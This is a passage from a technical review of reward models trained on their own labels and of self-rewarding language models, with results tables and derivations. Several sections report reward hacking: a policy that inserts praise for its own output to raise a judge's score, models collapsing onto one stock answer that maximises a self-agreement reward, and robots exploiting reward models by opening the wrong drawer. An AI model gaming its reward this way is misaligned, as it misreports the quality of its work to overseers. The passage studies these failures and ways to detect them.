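After each round, the program discards the trained reward model and trains a new one from random numbers, keeping only the new pseudo-labels. Retraining takes little compute because the trained part is tiny. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers and stays frozen. PerSPL learns two to five scoring rules on top, and each user's standard is a weighted average of them. With two rules, one number describes a user, which helps explain how nine comparisons can be enough. The restart removes errors in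 the small trained part but not any in Skywork's numbers.

### What the unlabelled responses added

Xu and colleagues tested PerSPL on users whose comparisons trained the shared scoring rules and on new users who supplied only a small set of comparisons. The users are simulated in PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2 and real in the Reddit summaries and Chatbot Arena conversations. The table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons that each method got right, with standard deviations over five runs. The best competing method was LoRe on PersonalLLM and Chatbot Arena, and MRM on HelpSteer2 and the Reddit summaries. LoRe has the same small trained part as PerSPL, and MRM learns a starting point that it can quickly adapt to a new user.

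| Benchmark | Training users: PerSPL | Best rival | New users: PerSPL | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 95.7 ± 0.2 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 95.5 ± 0.2 | 94.0 ± 0.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 70.7 ± 0.3 | 71.2 ± 0.8 | 70.9 ± 0.4 |
| Reddit, 100 labels per user | 70.7 ± 1.2 | 70.0 ± 1.0 | 70.1 ± 0.6 | 69.8 ± 0.6 |
| Reddit, 150 labels per user | 70.9 ± 0.9 | 70.0 ± 1.1 | 70.3 ± 0.7 | 69.6 ± 0.7 |
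| Chatbot Arena | 83.0 ± 3.0 | 81.3 ± 2.1 | 81.0 ± 2.4 | 78.4 ± 2.1 |

PerSPL came first in every column, but mostly by about a point. On Chatbot Arena, its lead for training users is smaller than either method's spread. All methods used the same data splits in each run, so the difference within runs is a fairer measure. For training users, it averaged 1.7 points (95% interval 0.1 to 3.5). The interval covers only variation between five runs that reshuffled the same 38 people, so it doesn't show how PerSPL would do with different people.

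The lead over rivals mixes the effect of self-labelling with every other difference between the methods. To separate them, Xu and colleagues switched centring and the unlabelled responses on and off. These are the results for training users:

| Training | HelpSteer2 | Reddit, 100 labels | Reddit, 150 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 70.9% | 69.5% | 69.0% |
| Labels and centring | 70.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
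| Labels and unlabelled responses, no centring | 66.5% | 63.7% | 62.5% |
| All three | 71.6% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

Self-labelling lowered performance by between four and seven points without centring, but raised it by between 0.7 and 1.8 points with centring. The pattern was the same on a harder version of HelpSteer2 with more diverse users. Centring alone made almost no difference, as expected, because its penalty acts on the part of the score that cancels within a pair.

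For new users, the unlabelled responses added between 0.0 and 0.6 points, and only one of the four intervals excluded zero. On HelpSteer2, the version trained on labels alone already scored slightly higher than the best rival, so self-labelling accounts for only part of the full method's lead. Xu and colleagues ran these tests on HelpSteer2 and Reddit but not on Chatbot Arena, where the lead for real users was largest.

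It is also unclear whether centring helps for the reason they give. On HelpSteer2, it raised the accuracy of the most confident tenth of the candidate pseudo-labels by 2.2 points. On Reddit, where leaving it out hurt most, a similar measure changed by −1.2 ± 3.7 points. The confidence threshold mattered even less. Lowering it to 0.5 on the harder version of HelpSteer2 made the program accept nearly every response, but reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points.

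### A language model that judges its own writing

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) dropped the separate reward model in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. To make the scoring examples, they had the model score answers out of five with short justifications, and kept the examples that ranked the answers as people had.

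In each round, a fixed model writes new prompts, and the model in training writes four answers to each. It gives every answer three scores out of five, and the program averages them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a comparison, unless they tie. The model then trains on these comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. The first round produced 3,964 comparisons and the second 6,942.

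On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% before self-labelling to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found that the later models did better. But average answer length more than doubled over the two rounds, and they note that length is known to correlate with judged quality. They found no improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning on AlpacaEval. Scores on some standard benchmarks fell, for example from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of difficult science questions.

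They also tested the judge directly, by comparing its rankings with human rankings that they had kept out of training:

| Training so far | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Human-written answers | 65.1% |
| And marking examples checked against human rankings | 78.7% |
| And one round of self-labelling | 80.4% |
| And two rounds of self-labelling | 81.7% |

The judge became more accurate while training on its own verdicts, which is important evidence that such training need not make it worse. However, training on examples of marking improved agreement by 13.6 points, while the two rounds of self-labelling added only 3.0. The test set had 541 examples, so gains of one or two points could be chance. The wording of the judge's instructions mattered far more. With a different five-point scale, the model trained only on human-written answers agreed with people 26.6% of the time instead of 65.1%.

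Human labels can also guide the judge throughout its training. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 8B write out its reasoning before choosing between two answers, then checked its choices against existing preference labels. Before training, the judge was right on 67.8% of the test pairs, compared with 73% to 74% for ordinary reward models. Training it only on its own reasoning that led to correct choices left its accuracy at 67.4%. Training it to prefer that reasoning over reasoning it had written that led to wrong choices raised its accuracy to 73.9%.

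### Checking whether successive models agree

Yuan's model had 70 billion parameters. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, report that models of about a tenth of that size are poor at marking answers, and that their performance fell after the first round of training on such marks. They therefore use a reward that DPO defines implicitly:

$$r(x, y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

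Here $\pi_t(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the initial model. An answer scores well if training has made it more probable.

To check these scores, CREAM ranks five answers to each prompt twice, once with the current model and once with the model from the previous round. Five answers form ten pairs, so if the two rankings agree on eight pairs, the consistency is 0.8. CREAM averages the consistency over all prompts and uses the result, $C$, as the label for every comparison in that round. If $C$ is 0.73, the preferred answer gets a label of 0.73 instead of 1, and training stops widening the gap between the two answers once the prediction reaches 0.73, at a gap of about 1.0. If $C$ is 0.92, it stops at a gap of 2.4.

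CREAM uses one average for all pairs, so a pair that both models rank the same way gets the same softened label as a pair they rank differently. The algorithm is therefore less selective than Wang and colleagues suggest when they describe it as learning only from pairs on which the models agree.

They tested two models from Meta on three sets of science questions, one set of questions about social situations and one set of maths word problems. The table shows average accuracy. "Fixed softening" replaces $C$ with a constant, which they chose by trying several values. The external reward model also had access to the correct answers.

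| Training | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-labelling | 80.2% | 49.4% |
| Two rounds of plain self-rewarding | 80.7% | 40.1% |
| Two rounds with fixed softening | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| Two rounds of CREAM | 83.4% | 50.5% |
| Two rounds with the external reward model | 82.1% | 59.4% |

Plain self-rewarding made Llama 2 lose nine points. CREAM prevented this loss, but so did softening the labels by a fixed amount, so most of the protection for this weaker model came from softening the labels rather than from measuring agreement. On Llama 3, however, measuring agreement added two points. CREAM's total gain on Llama 2 was about one point, compared with ten from outside information.

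In plain self-rewarding, successive models agreed on 39% of pairs after the first round and 46% after the second, less than the 50% expected by chance. With CREAM, agreement rose to 73% and then 92%, but the models' rankings were right on at most 70% of the pairs with known answers. If the 92% and 70% figures applied to the same pairs, the last two models would disagree on only 8% and the newer one would be wrong on at least 30%, so they would make the same mistake on at least 22%. A consistency check can't find those shared mistakes, because it only compares the model with an earlier version of itself.

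When an external reward model supplied the second ranking, Llama 2's average after one round rose from 48.8% to 50.2%, while Llama 3's hardly changed. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) gets its second judgement from inside the model, as its title indicates, so the two judgements could share mistakes there too. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weak results in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of whole answers.

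### What the theory of self-rewarding proves

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, claim the first rigorous guarantees for this kind of training. They argue that one round can fail badly if the initial model is poor, but that repeated rounds overcome a bad start. Their proof uses a simple reward, the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives to an answer:

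$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

A model therefore rewards whatever it already assigns a high probability. Yuan's judge, by contrast, scores answers against written criteria and was trained on human rankings, and CREAM rewards the change in probability since the start of training. Still, the assumption matches some existing methods. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a group of recent methods for reasoning tasks that reward a model's confidence without using any labels.

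The theory measures a model's starting quality by its condition number, $\kappa_0$. This is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the model's most probable answer. If that answer always has a probability of 0.5, the condition number is 2, and if it has 0.01, the number is 100. For one round with $n$ training examples, Fu and colleagues prove that in some hard cases every possible method must satisfy

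$$P\left[\pi_1(y_1^* \mid x) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\right] \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

Here $y_1^*$ is the trained model's most probable answer, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce. The symbol $\gtrsim$ means "at least, apart from constants and minor factors". The left side is the probability of failure, where failure means that the model gives $y_1^*$ a probability of at most one half. This definition does not consider whether the answer is correct or whether a person would prefer it.

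The definition makes some sense for a question with a single short answer, but it suits ordinary writing poorly because there are many good ways to word the same reply. If a model gives each word of a 100-word reply a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about 0.00003. To count as a success, the model would have to write the same text more than half of the time, which requires an average probability of more than 0.993 per word.

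For $T$ rounds, the main theorem sets an upper limit on how often the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Apart from constants and minor factors, the limit is

$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}, \qquad B_T = \sqrt{\kappa_0}\,\left(1+\sqrt{nc}\right)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The constant $c$ is the lowest probability of the model's most likely answer across all prompts and rounds, including the start, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of the most likely and second most likely answers. The term $B_T$ contains the condition number of the initial model and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while $A$ stays the same. Fu and colleagues conclude from this that the effect of a poor initial model vanishes.

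The definitions weaken that conclusion. No favourite answer has a probability below $c$, so the average of the reciprocal of that probability is at most $1/c$, and $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$ is at most $1/\sqrt{c}$. The term that vanishes is therefore never larger than the term that stays, so even infinitely many rounds reduce the sum $A + B_T$ by at most half. If the initial model is very unsure about some prompt, $c$ is small and the remaining term is large, however long training continues.

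The reward also leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. At the minimum of Fu and colleagues' training loss, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old one raised to the power $1 + 1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the weight on staying close to the previous model. With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three. This counts as progress under the theorem, and the smaller $\beta$ it assumes would make the change faster.

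The same arithmetic shows how such training could help. If the right answer starts with a probability of 0.6, three rounds raise it to 0.96. Whether this kind of self-rewarding improves a model therefore depends on how often its most probable answer is already right, which the theorem neither assumes nor measures. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". Training on a finite set of examples could also change which answer is most probable, but the theorem gives no reason to expect people to prefer the new one.

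## How does training on its own judgements go wrong, and how can that be detected?

A reward model that labels its own pairs can reinforce its mistakes, much as self-rewarding can reinforce a wrong answer that a model already favours. For example, if the reward model confidently ranks a hovering gripper above one that has grasped the handle, every pseudo-label on such a pair increases the difference in reward that a later human label has to correct.

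### Mistakes that become labels

Suppose a program adds 900 pseudo-labels, 20% of them wrong, to 100 human labels, 10% of them wrong. The combined set has 10 + 180 = 190 wrong labels out of 1,000, so the error rate rises from 10% to 19%. If the program averages the two kinds of label separately and weights them equally, as SURF does, the effective rate is 15%. The number of correct labels also rises, from 90 to 810, so whether the larger set is better depends on which comparisons are mislabelled.

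Random mistakes partly cancel. If a fifth of the labels on every kind of pair are wrong, the other four fifths still push the scores the right way, so the reward model learns the right ranking, although it is less confident than it should be. But suppose all 180 wrong pseudo-labels compare a hovering gripper with one that holds the handle, and a person has labelled only five such pairs, all correctly. Wrong labels on these pairs outnumber right ones by 36 to 1, so the model learns the wrong ranking.

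Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured the difference between random and systematic reward errors in language models that learn to solve maths problems. They took a fixed set of responses from a small model and computed the direction in which training with correct rewards would move it. They then flipped some of the rewards and compared the new direction with the original. A cosine of 1 means that the directions are the same, and a negative cosine means that training would partly undo the effect of training with correct rewards. In one version they flipped rewards at random, and in the other they flipped the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, which favours short responses on every problem.

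| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine, random flips | Cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The estimates include a correction for sampling noise, which can take them slightly above 1. Randomly flipped judgements only shorten the average step. At an error rate of 20%, the average step keeps 60% of its length, because the wrong 20% of judgements cancel out another 20%. The remaining noise grows slowly, since a hundred equal steps in unrelated directions add up to about ten times the length of one step, compared with a hundred times for steps in the same direction.

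Self-made labels don't always contain systematic mistakes. When Wilson and colleagues replaced the correct answer with the model's most frequent answer on five models, the resulting errors were no more related to each other than random ones. An off-the-shelf reward model did slightly worse, with a cosine of 0.98, because its preferences recur across problems. But matching directions did not lead to equal results. After 20 training steps, majority-vote accuracy on 500 problems had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with self-made labels and to 84.5% with correct ones.

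Their result also relies on thousands of fresh responses at every step. A robot's reward model instead trains repeatedly on the same few comparisons and can memorise the wrong labels, which may be why randomly flipping 10% of the labels did so much damage in B-Pref.

More data doesn't remove a systematic mistake. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates majorities that are wrong because of too few samples from those that are wrong because the model's most frequent answer is wrong. Sampling more answers corrects the first kind of error, but in the second it makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. In the paper's error bound, the term for wrong preference labels may not shrink as the number of comparisons grows.

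One remedy is to correct a few pseudo-labels with true labels. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the best choice was to correct those whose training signal differed most from that of the true label. Training still collapsed under the other selection rules tested, including random choice. However, the test used the true labels to choose the pairs, and a real user would have to estimate which pairs to correct.

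### Collapse onto one answer

When the reward measures only agreement among the model's own answers, errors can also grow until the model gives the same answer to every question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 17,400 difficult maths problems. They had the model write 32 solutions to each problem, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded the solutions that reached it.

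For the first few hundred steps, accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as in training on the true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about twice the starting level, and then fell sharply. As it fell, the self-assigned reward and the model's statistical distance from its starting point both jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by one stock answer. This earns the maximum reward, because the reward measures how often the model's answers match one another.

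Two later examples show how complete the collapse can be. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and received full reward both times. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a model came to answer 1 to nearly every problem. Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1.

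Careful tuning seems to delay collapse rather than prevent it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested five self-reward methods and tuned four of their main hyperparameters. Training eventually degraded under nearly all settings, and even the most stable ones led to collapse after about 1,000 steps.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse how much exploration it takes to stop this. Exploration here means any part of the training that keeps the model's probability spread over several answers. They start with one problem that has $n$ possible answers. The model gives answer $i$ a score $z_i$, which it converts into a probability $p_i$. With simple smoothing of strength $c$, training changes the score at the rate

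$$p_i\Big(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Big) + c\left(\frac{1}{n} - p_i\right)$$

The chance that another sample agrees with answer $i$ is $p_i$, and the sum is the average chance of agreement. The left-hand term therefore raises answers that are more popular than average, and the right-hand term pulls every answer back towards an equal share. If one answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally, the two forces balance when

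$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

The right side is largest at $M = \tfrac12$, where it equals $n/(4(n-1))$. This leads to three regimes, shown here for ten possible answers:

- Below $c = 1/n = 0.1$, only collapsed states are stable, and the model almost always settles on the answer that was most popular at the start.
- Above $c = n/(4(n-1)) = 0.278$, every model spreads out evenly, including one that has already collapsed.
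- Between these values, the starting point decides. At $c = 0.2$, a favourite that starts at 0.20 fades to an equal share, while one that starts at 0.30 climbs to about 0.76.

Preventing collapse therefore takes less exploration than reversing it, and prevention takes the least at the start of training. Hwang and Hwang tested the reversal with a small language model that answered ten-option questions with a single letter. For groups of 16 samples, the predicted upper boundary was $c = 0.243$. In four runs, they slowly raised $c$, and the collapsed model's answers spread out at that value or within one measurement of it.

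An even spread over all answers is useless for solving problems, so they also studied a gentler method, a bonus for rare answers. If $N$ of the $G$ sampled answers are the same, each of them earns a bonus of $c\log(G/N)$. Near collapse, a typical mixed group has $G-1$ copies of the favourite and one other answer. The favourite earns 1 for agreement plus a small bonus of $c\log(G/(G-1))$, and the odd answer earns $c\log G$. The odd answer comes out ahead when

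$$c > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

For groups of eight, the threshold is 0.514. GRPO, a common training algorithm, divides the rewards by their spread within each group. A bonus added after that division has to be two to three times as large.

The test used 128 maths problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Without the bonus, the model gave one answer at least 95% of the time on 66% to 79% of the problems where it had not already nearly settled on an answer. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced that share to at most 1.9%, while adding it after the division left the share at 62% to 77%. With the bonus added before the division, at least one of 32 samples was correct on 71.0% of the problems, compared with 56.1% without the bonus, but a single sample was correct only 36.5% of the time, compared with 48.1%.

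Hwang and Hwang prove for a single problem that any method that treats all answers alike keeps them in the same order, from most to least common, so exploration of this kind can't correct a wrong answer that is already the most common. When a separate reward model picked the best of 32 samples, its choice was right on 56.9% of the problems for the model trained with an exploration bonus, 52.6% for the model trained without it, and 60.3% for the untrained model.

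Shafayat and colleagues tried three other remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they found with true answers to 1% of the problems, about 174. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so this small sample was enough.
- They took all the labels from the untrained model instead of updating them. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which prevented collapse over three passes through the data.

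The evidence on fixed labels conflicts. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the untrained model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but preserved much less of the useful training direction. *Co-rewarding* (2025) instead checks answers to a question against answers to a rephrased version of it, and its voting accuracy stayed stable where the accuracy of plain majority voting declined sharply. *Don't Peek at the Answer* prevents training from directly reinforcing the words of the final answer, which kept accuracy close to the level reached by training on true answers.

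A robot's reward model is less likely to suffer this total collapse because its training data usually still includes human comparisons. Training on them penalizes the model for scoring everything alike, but it may not correct a bias in the comparisons themselves.

### Inherited and self-favouring biases

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for language models, four of them at or near the top of the field. All five had biases that training on human preferences had failed to remove or had introduced:

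- An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, trained to avoid that bias, sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.
- When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.
- On questions they otherwise got right, the models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

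They also found a bias towards or against the writing styles of particular language models. They measured it by correlating the rewards for 4,800 responses with how probable each response was under one language model relative to a panel of others. The average correlation was about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with individual language models. These larger correlations mean that style accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in how responses rank.

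Some of the correlations were negative, so these figures don't show that a model always prefers its own style. But self-rewarding can produce such a preference. Fu and colleagues' reward, for instance, is the probability the model assigns to its own text, so a more familiar answer gets a higher reward by definition. PerSPL may inherit similar biases, because Xu and colleagues build it on a frozen model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which supplied three of the five models in these tests.

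Fein and colleagues reduced some of the biases with a simple method. To correct length bias, they averaged a reward model's internal activations over long correct answers, subtracted the average over short correct ones, and deleted the resulting direction from the model's calculations. The same method reduced the biases about uncertainty and answer position. With all three corrections, average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed for the bias toward agreeing with users, because deleting that direction also made the models less likely to agree with correct suggestions. They class style sensitivity as similarly hard to correct.

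Training on a model's own output can strengthen a bias before ordinary checks reveal it. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model on short biographies that it had partly written itself. After one round, the difference in how it recognised men's and women's occupations rose from 13.2 to 15.8, while its score on a general knowledge test barely moved, from 42.1 to 42.0. The model also got better at predicting its training text, but this wasn't evidence of improvement because the model had written a growing share of that text.

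The gap was 20.4 by the fourth round. With a different way of generating the biographies, the gap peaked at 18.8 after two rounds, then shrank as the model got worse at recognising occupations overall. The experiment used generated text rather than preference labels, so it shows only that this kind of feedback loop can occur.

A policy can also learn to exploit a separate judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a language model to predict how computer systems respond to commands, with another language model scoring each prediction. The policy began to insert praise for its own output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the score without making the prediction more accurate.

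To counter this, the developers added a rule-based check. For some training examples, a program tests whether the prediction is correct and awards 0 or 25 points. Wording cannot influence this check. The judge's score also goes up to 25, and the developers combine the two at a ratio of nine to one in favour of the judge. If the ratio works as a simple weighting, failing the check lowers the combined score by 2.5 points, and the policy would have to gain almost three points from the judge to offset this. The developers also told the judge to mark predictable content by exact match, so that praise there earns nothing, and gave it only the prediction, without the policy's reasoning.

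### Behaviour that the reward model overrates

Self-praise is one example of exploitation, in which a policy finds whatever the reward model scores too highly. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured exploitation in simulated robots. Their planner starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations. At each moment it generates 256 variations on that policy's plan, scores them with a reward model trained on comparisons, and executes the first action of their weighted average. A "harder" search gives more weight to the highest-scoring plans.

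For a drawer-opening task, one labeller compared 300 pairs of clips without access to their true rewards. Excluding ties, 97.6% of the labels matched the true ranking. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the weakest search but in none of 20 runs with stronger search, although the imitation policy alone succeeded every time. A planner that used the true reward scored 1,090, compared with 898 for the imitation policy, so search itself wasn't the problem.

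Across the tasks tested, harder search cut the true reward by up to 76%, while accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed between 75% and 97%. More labels helped on only one task. With 2,000 simulated labels, hard search no longer reduced the true reward on the drawer task, but on a plate-sliding task it still cut the true reward from 977 to 319.

Held-out accuracy misses the problem because it averages over ordinary pairs, while the planner looks for the plan with the highest score, which is often one with a large error in its favour. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across the candidate plans. Bakshi and Bose prove that

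$$|\text{true gain} - \text{predicted gain}| \;\le\; \sigma_e\, s$$

where $s$ measures how unevenly the planner weights the plans. If it puts all the weight on the best of $N$ plans, $s$ is $\sqrt{N-1}$, or about 16 for 256 plans. With bell-shaped scores, the best of 256 beats the average by at most about 3.3 standard deviations. To guarantee any gain, the errors would therefore have to be less than about a fifth as spread out as the scores. For 10,000 plans, they would have to be less than a twentieth. This is a worst case, but it explains why a longer search needs a better reward model.

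A policy can also exploit its reward model while its success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images. The table shows how often the robot succeeded and how often it opened the wrong drawer.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
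| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's own success signal | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer on corrected images | +14.1 points | +1.9 points |

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the success signal. Robometer had looked accurate before training because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer failure, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure hid this weakness because it included many failures in which the robot achieved little.

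Training of this kind multiplies the probability of each outcome by an amount that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose 17% of outcomes are successes, 14% are wrong-drawer failures and 69% are harmless failures. If the first two both gain a factor of 2.7 relative to the third, the shares become 30%, 25% and 45%. Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though the reward model scores them no higher than successes.

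Luo and colleagues turned this into a check to run before training. They sort the starting policy's attempts by outcome and see which failures score higher than the attempts they could replace. On a block-stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements Robometer training would make worse. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two. To fix the problem, they redraw the images with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. This requires a way to re-render the scene but no labels.

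Neither experiment retrained the reward model on its own labels, but self-labelling under SURF's rule could make exploitation worse. Behaviour that exploits the reward model enters the replay buffer with a high predicted reward. If the total predicted reward for a segment of this behaviour exceeds that of a better segment by 5, the pair passes the 0.99 threshold and the program labels the exploiting segment as preferred. Disagreement sampling would miss the pair if every model in the ensemble overrated that segment.

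The most effective remedy that Bakshi and Bose tried was to collect labels on the planner's own trajectories, as PEBBLE does. The safest was to limit the search according to the reward model's errors on 100 ranked pairs of the planner's candidate plans. With this limit, the planner earned 86% to 94% of the imitation policy's reward on the drawer and plate tasks, so the imitation policy without search would have done better there.

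### Detecting the problem

Some warning signs can be detected without labels. In the collapse experiments, the self-assigned reward jumped suddenly when accuracy fell. A program can also track how often the model gives its most common answer and how far training has moved it from its starting point. But a model that has learned a subtler bias may show none of these signs.

Ensemble disagreement also takes little extra work to measure once the models exist, but models that learn from the same labels can make the same mistakes. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, ensembles helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Self-labelling can further weaken disagreement as a signal, because models that all train on the same pseudo-labels will agree more whether or not those labels are right, as CREAM's successive models did.

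Comparing the learned reward with actual task success catches many cases of exploitation. If the drawer stays shut in 20 attempts, a person can see the failure without a statistical test. But the total success rate would not have revealed the wrong-drawer failures, because success was rising too, so the observer has to record each kind of failure separately. Tasks about style may also have no clear success to count.

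Held-out human labels test the reward model directly. With 200 comparisons and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} = 0.028$$

or 2.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%. If a program checks the model on a fresh set of 200 later, the standard error of the difference is 4 points, and only a fall of about 8 points would stand out clearly.

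Using the same 200 pairs each time makes the check more sensitive. If the model now gets ten pairs wrong that it used to get right, and four right that it used to get wrong, its accuracy has fallen by 3 points. The standard error is about 1.9 points, so the fall could still be due to chance. But old pairs gradually stop resembling the agent's current behaviour, which is where exploitation occurs.

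The same labels can test calibration, or whether the model is right on 90% of the pairs to which it gives a probability of 0.9. Confidence thresholds rely on calibration, and the pseudo-labels that Liu and colleagues accepted in LEASE were wrong more often than their threshold implied. Testing calibration takes even more labels, because each level of confidence needs its own sample. With 20 pairs near 0.9, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points. And if the people who check the reward model share its bias, as Bakshi and Bose point out, neither test will reveal that bias.

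Measuring an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 1,600 comparisons, or nearly two hours of judging at four seconds each. SURF's entire budget for Window Open was 400 comparisons. A user with that budget would have to set aside half of it for a check that could easily miss a five-point fall in accuracy.

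## Under what conditions has refinement helped?

A user with a few hundred comparisons can't test a reward model very precisely, so they must rely largely on published experiments to decide whether to add machine-made comparisons. The most useful experiments vary a single condition, such as the number of human labels, the number of those labels that are wrong, or the source of the unlabelled data.

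### The number of human labels

Park and colleagues trained Walker agents with 50, 100, 200 and 400 answers from a scripted teacher. SURF did better than PEBBLE in all four cases, and its lead was largest with 50 and 100 answers. Neither method can do much better than an agent trained on the true reward, so SURF has less room to improve on PEBBLE once PEBBLE gets close to that level.

Comparisons from an automatic score follow the same pattern. *Integrating task objectives for improved performance of preference-based reinforcement learning* (Hu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a fitness function, such as a test of whether the door is open, to sort whole attempts into good and bad. Its method, STL-PbRL, labels segments from good attempts as better than segments from bad ones and trains the reward model on these pairs as well as on the teacher's answers. On Door Open with 100 or 400 answers,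 conventional methods almost always failed, while STL-PbRL gave the agent a realistic chance of learning the task. The gap narrowed at 700 and 1,000 answers.

On Window Open, STL-PbRL reached a success rate of 100% with 100 answers, a quarter of the budget in SURF's own experiments. But a check for whether the window is open captures most of what that task requires. When Hu and colleagues trained a reward model on the automatic comparisons alone, without human labels, the agent made some progress but did worse than with the full method. One likely reason is that the program compares only good attempts with bad ones, so its comparisons never show which of two failures came closer to success.

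STL-PbRL improved on the other preference-based methods on Cheetah and Quadruped but not on Walker. Hu and colleagues attribute this to Walker being easy enough to learn from a few preferences. That can't be true at every label budget, since PEBBLE fell well short of SURF on Walker with 100 labels. The benefit of refinement seems to depend on how much the available labels leave the agent to learn, and easy tasks need fewer labels before little is left.

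More labels did not shrink the lead of PerSPL, the method for personalised language reward models. On the harder version of HelpSteer2, Xu and colleagues gave each training user 50, 100 or 200 comparisons, and PerSPL stayed 0.8 to 1.1 points ahead of MRM, the strongest rival there. For new users, going from 10 to 50 comparisons raised PerSPL's accuracy only from 65.5% to 66.0%, while its lead grew from 0.8 to 1.3 points. The gap may have persisted because neither method was near a ceiling in these tests. These leads don't measure the effect of self-labelling alone.

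*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (VOTP) varies the number of labels from 5 to 1,000. Without pseudo-labels, the agent needed 50 to 100 labels to match the true reward on the D4RL locomotion datasets and about 1,000 on Meta-World. VOTP needed fewer on every dataset tested except one of the walking datasets. If ten labels are enough, VOTP saves 40 to 90 labels on D4RL, or three to six minutes of human time at four seconds per label, and over an hour on Meta-World.

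The same experiments include a reference run in which a scripted teacher labelled all the extra pairs. It scored 92.4 on D4RL, about the same as VOTP's 92.8, so correct labels for all 10,000 extra pairs would have added nothing. On Meta-World, averaging the four individual scores gives 73.1% for the reference run and 67.6% for VOTP, so better labels for the same pairs could have added about 5.5 points.

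### SURF in other researchers' experiments

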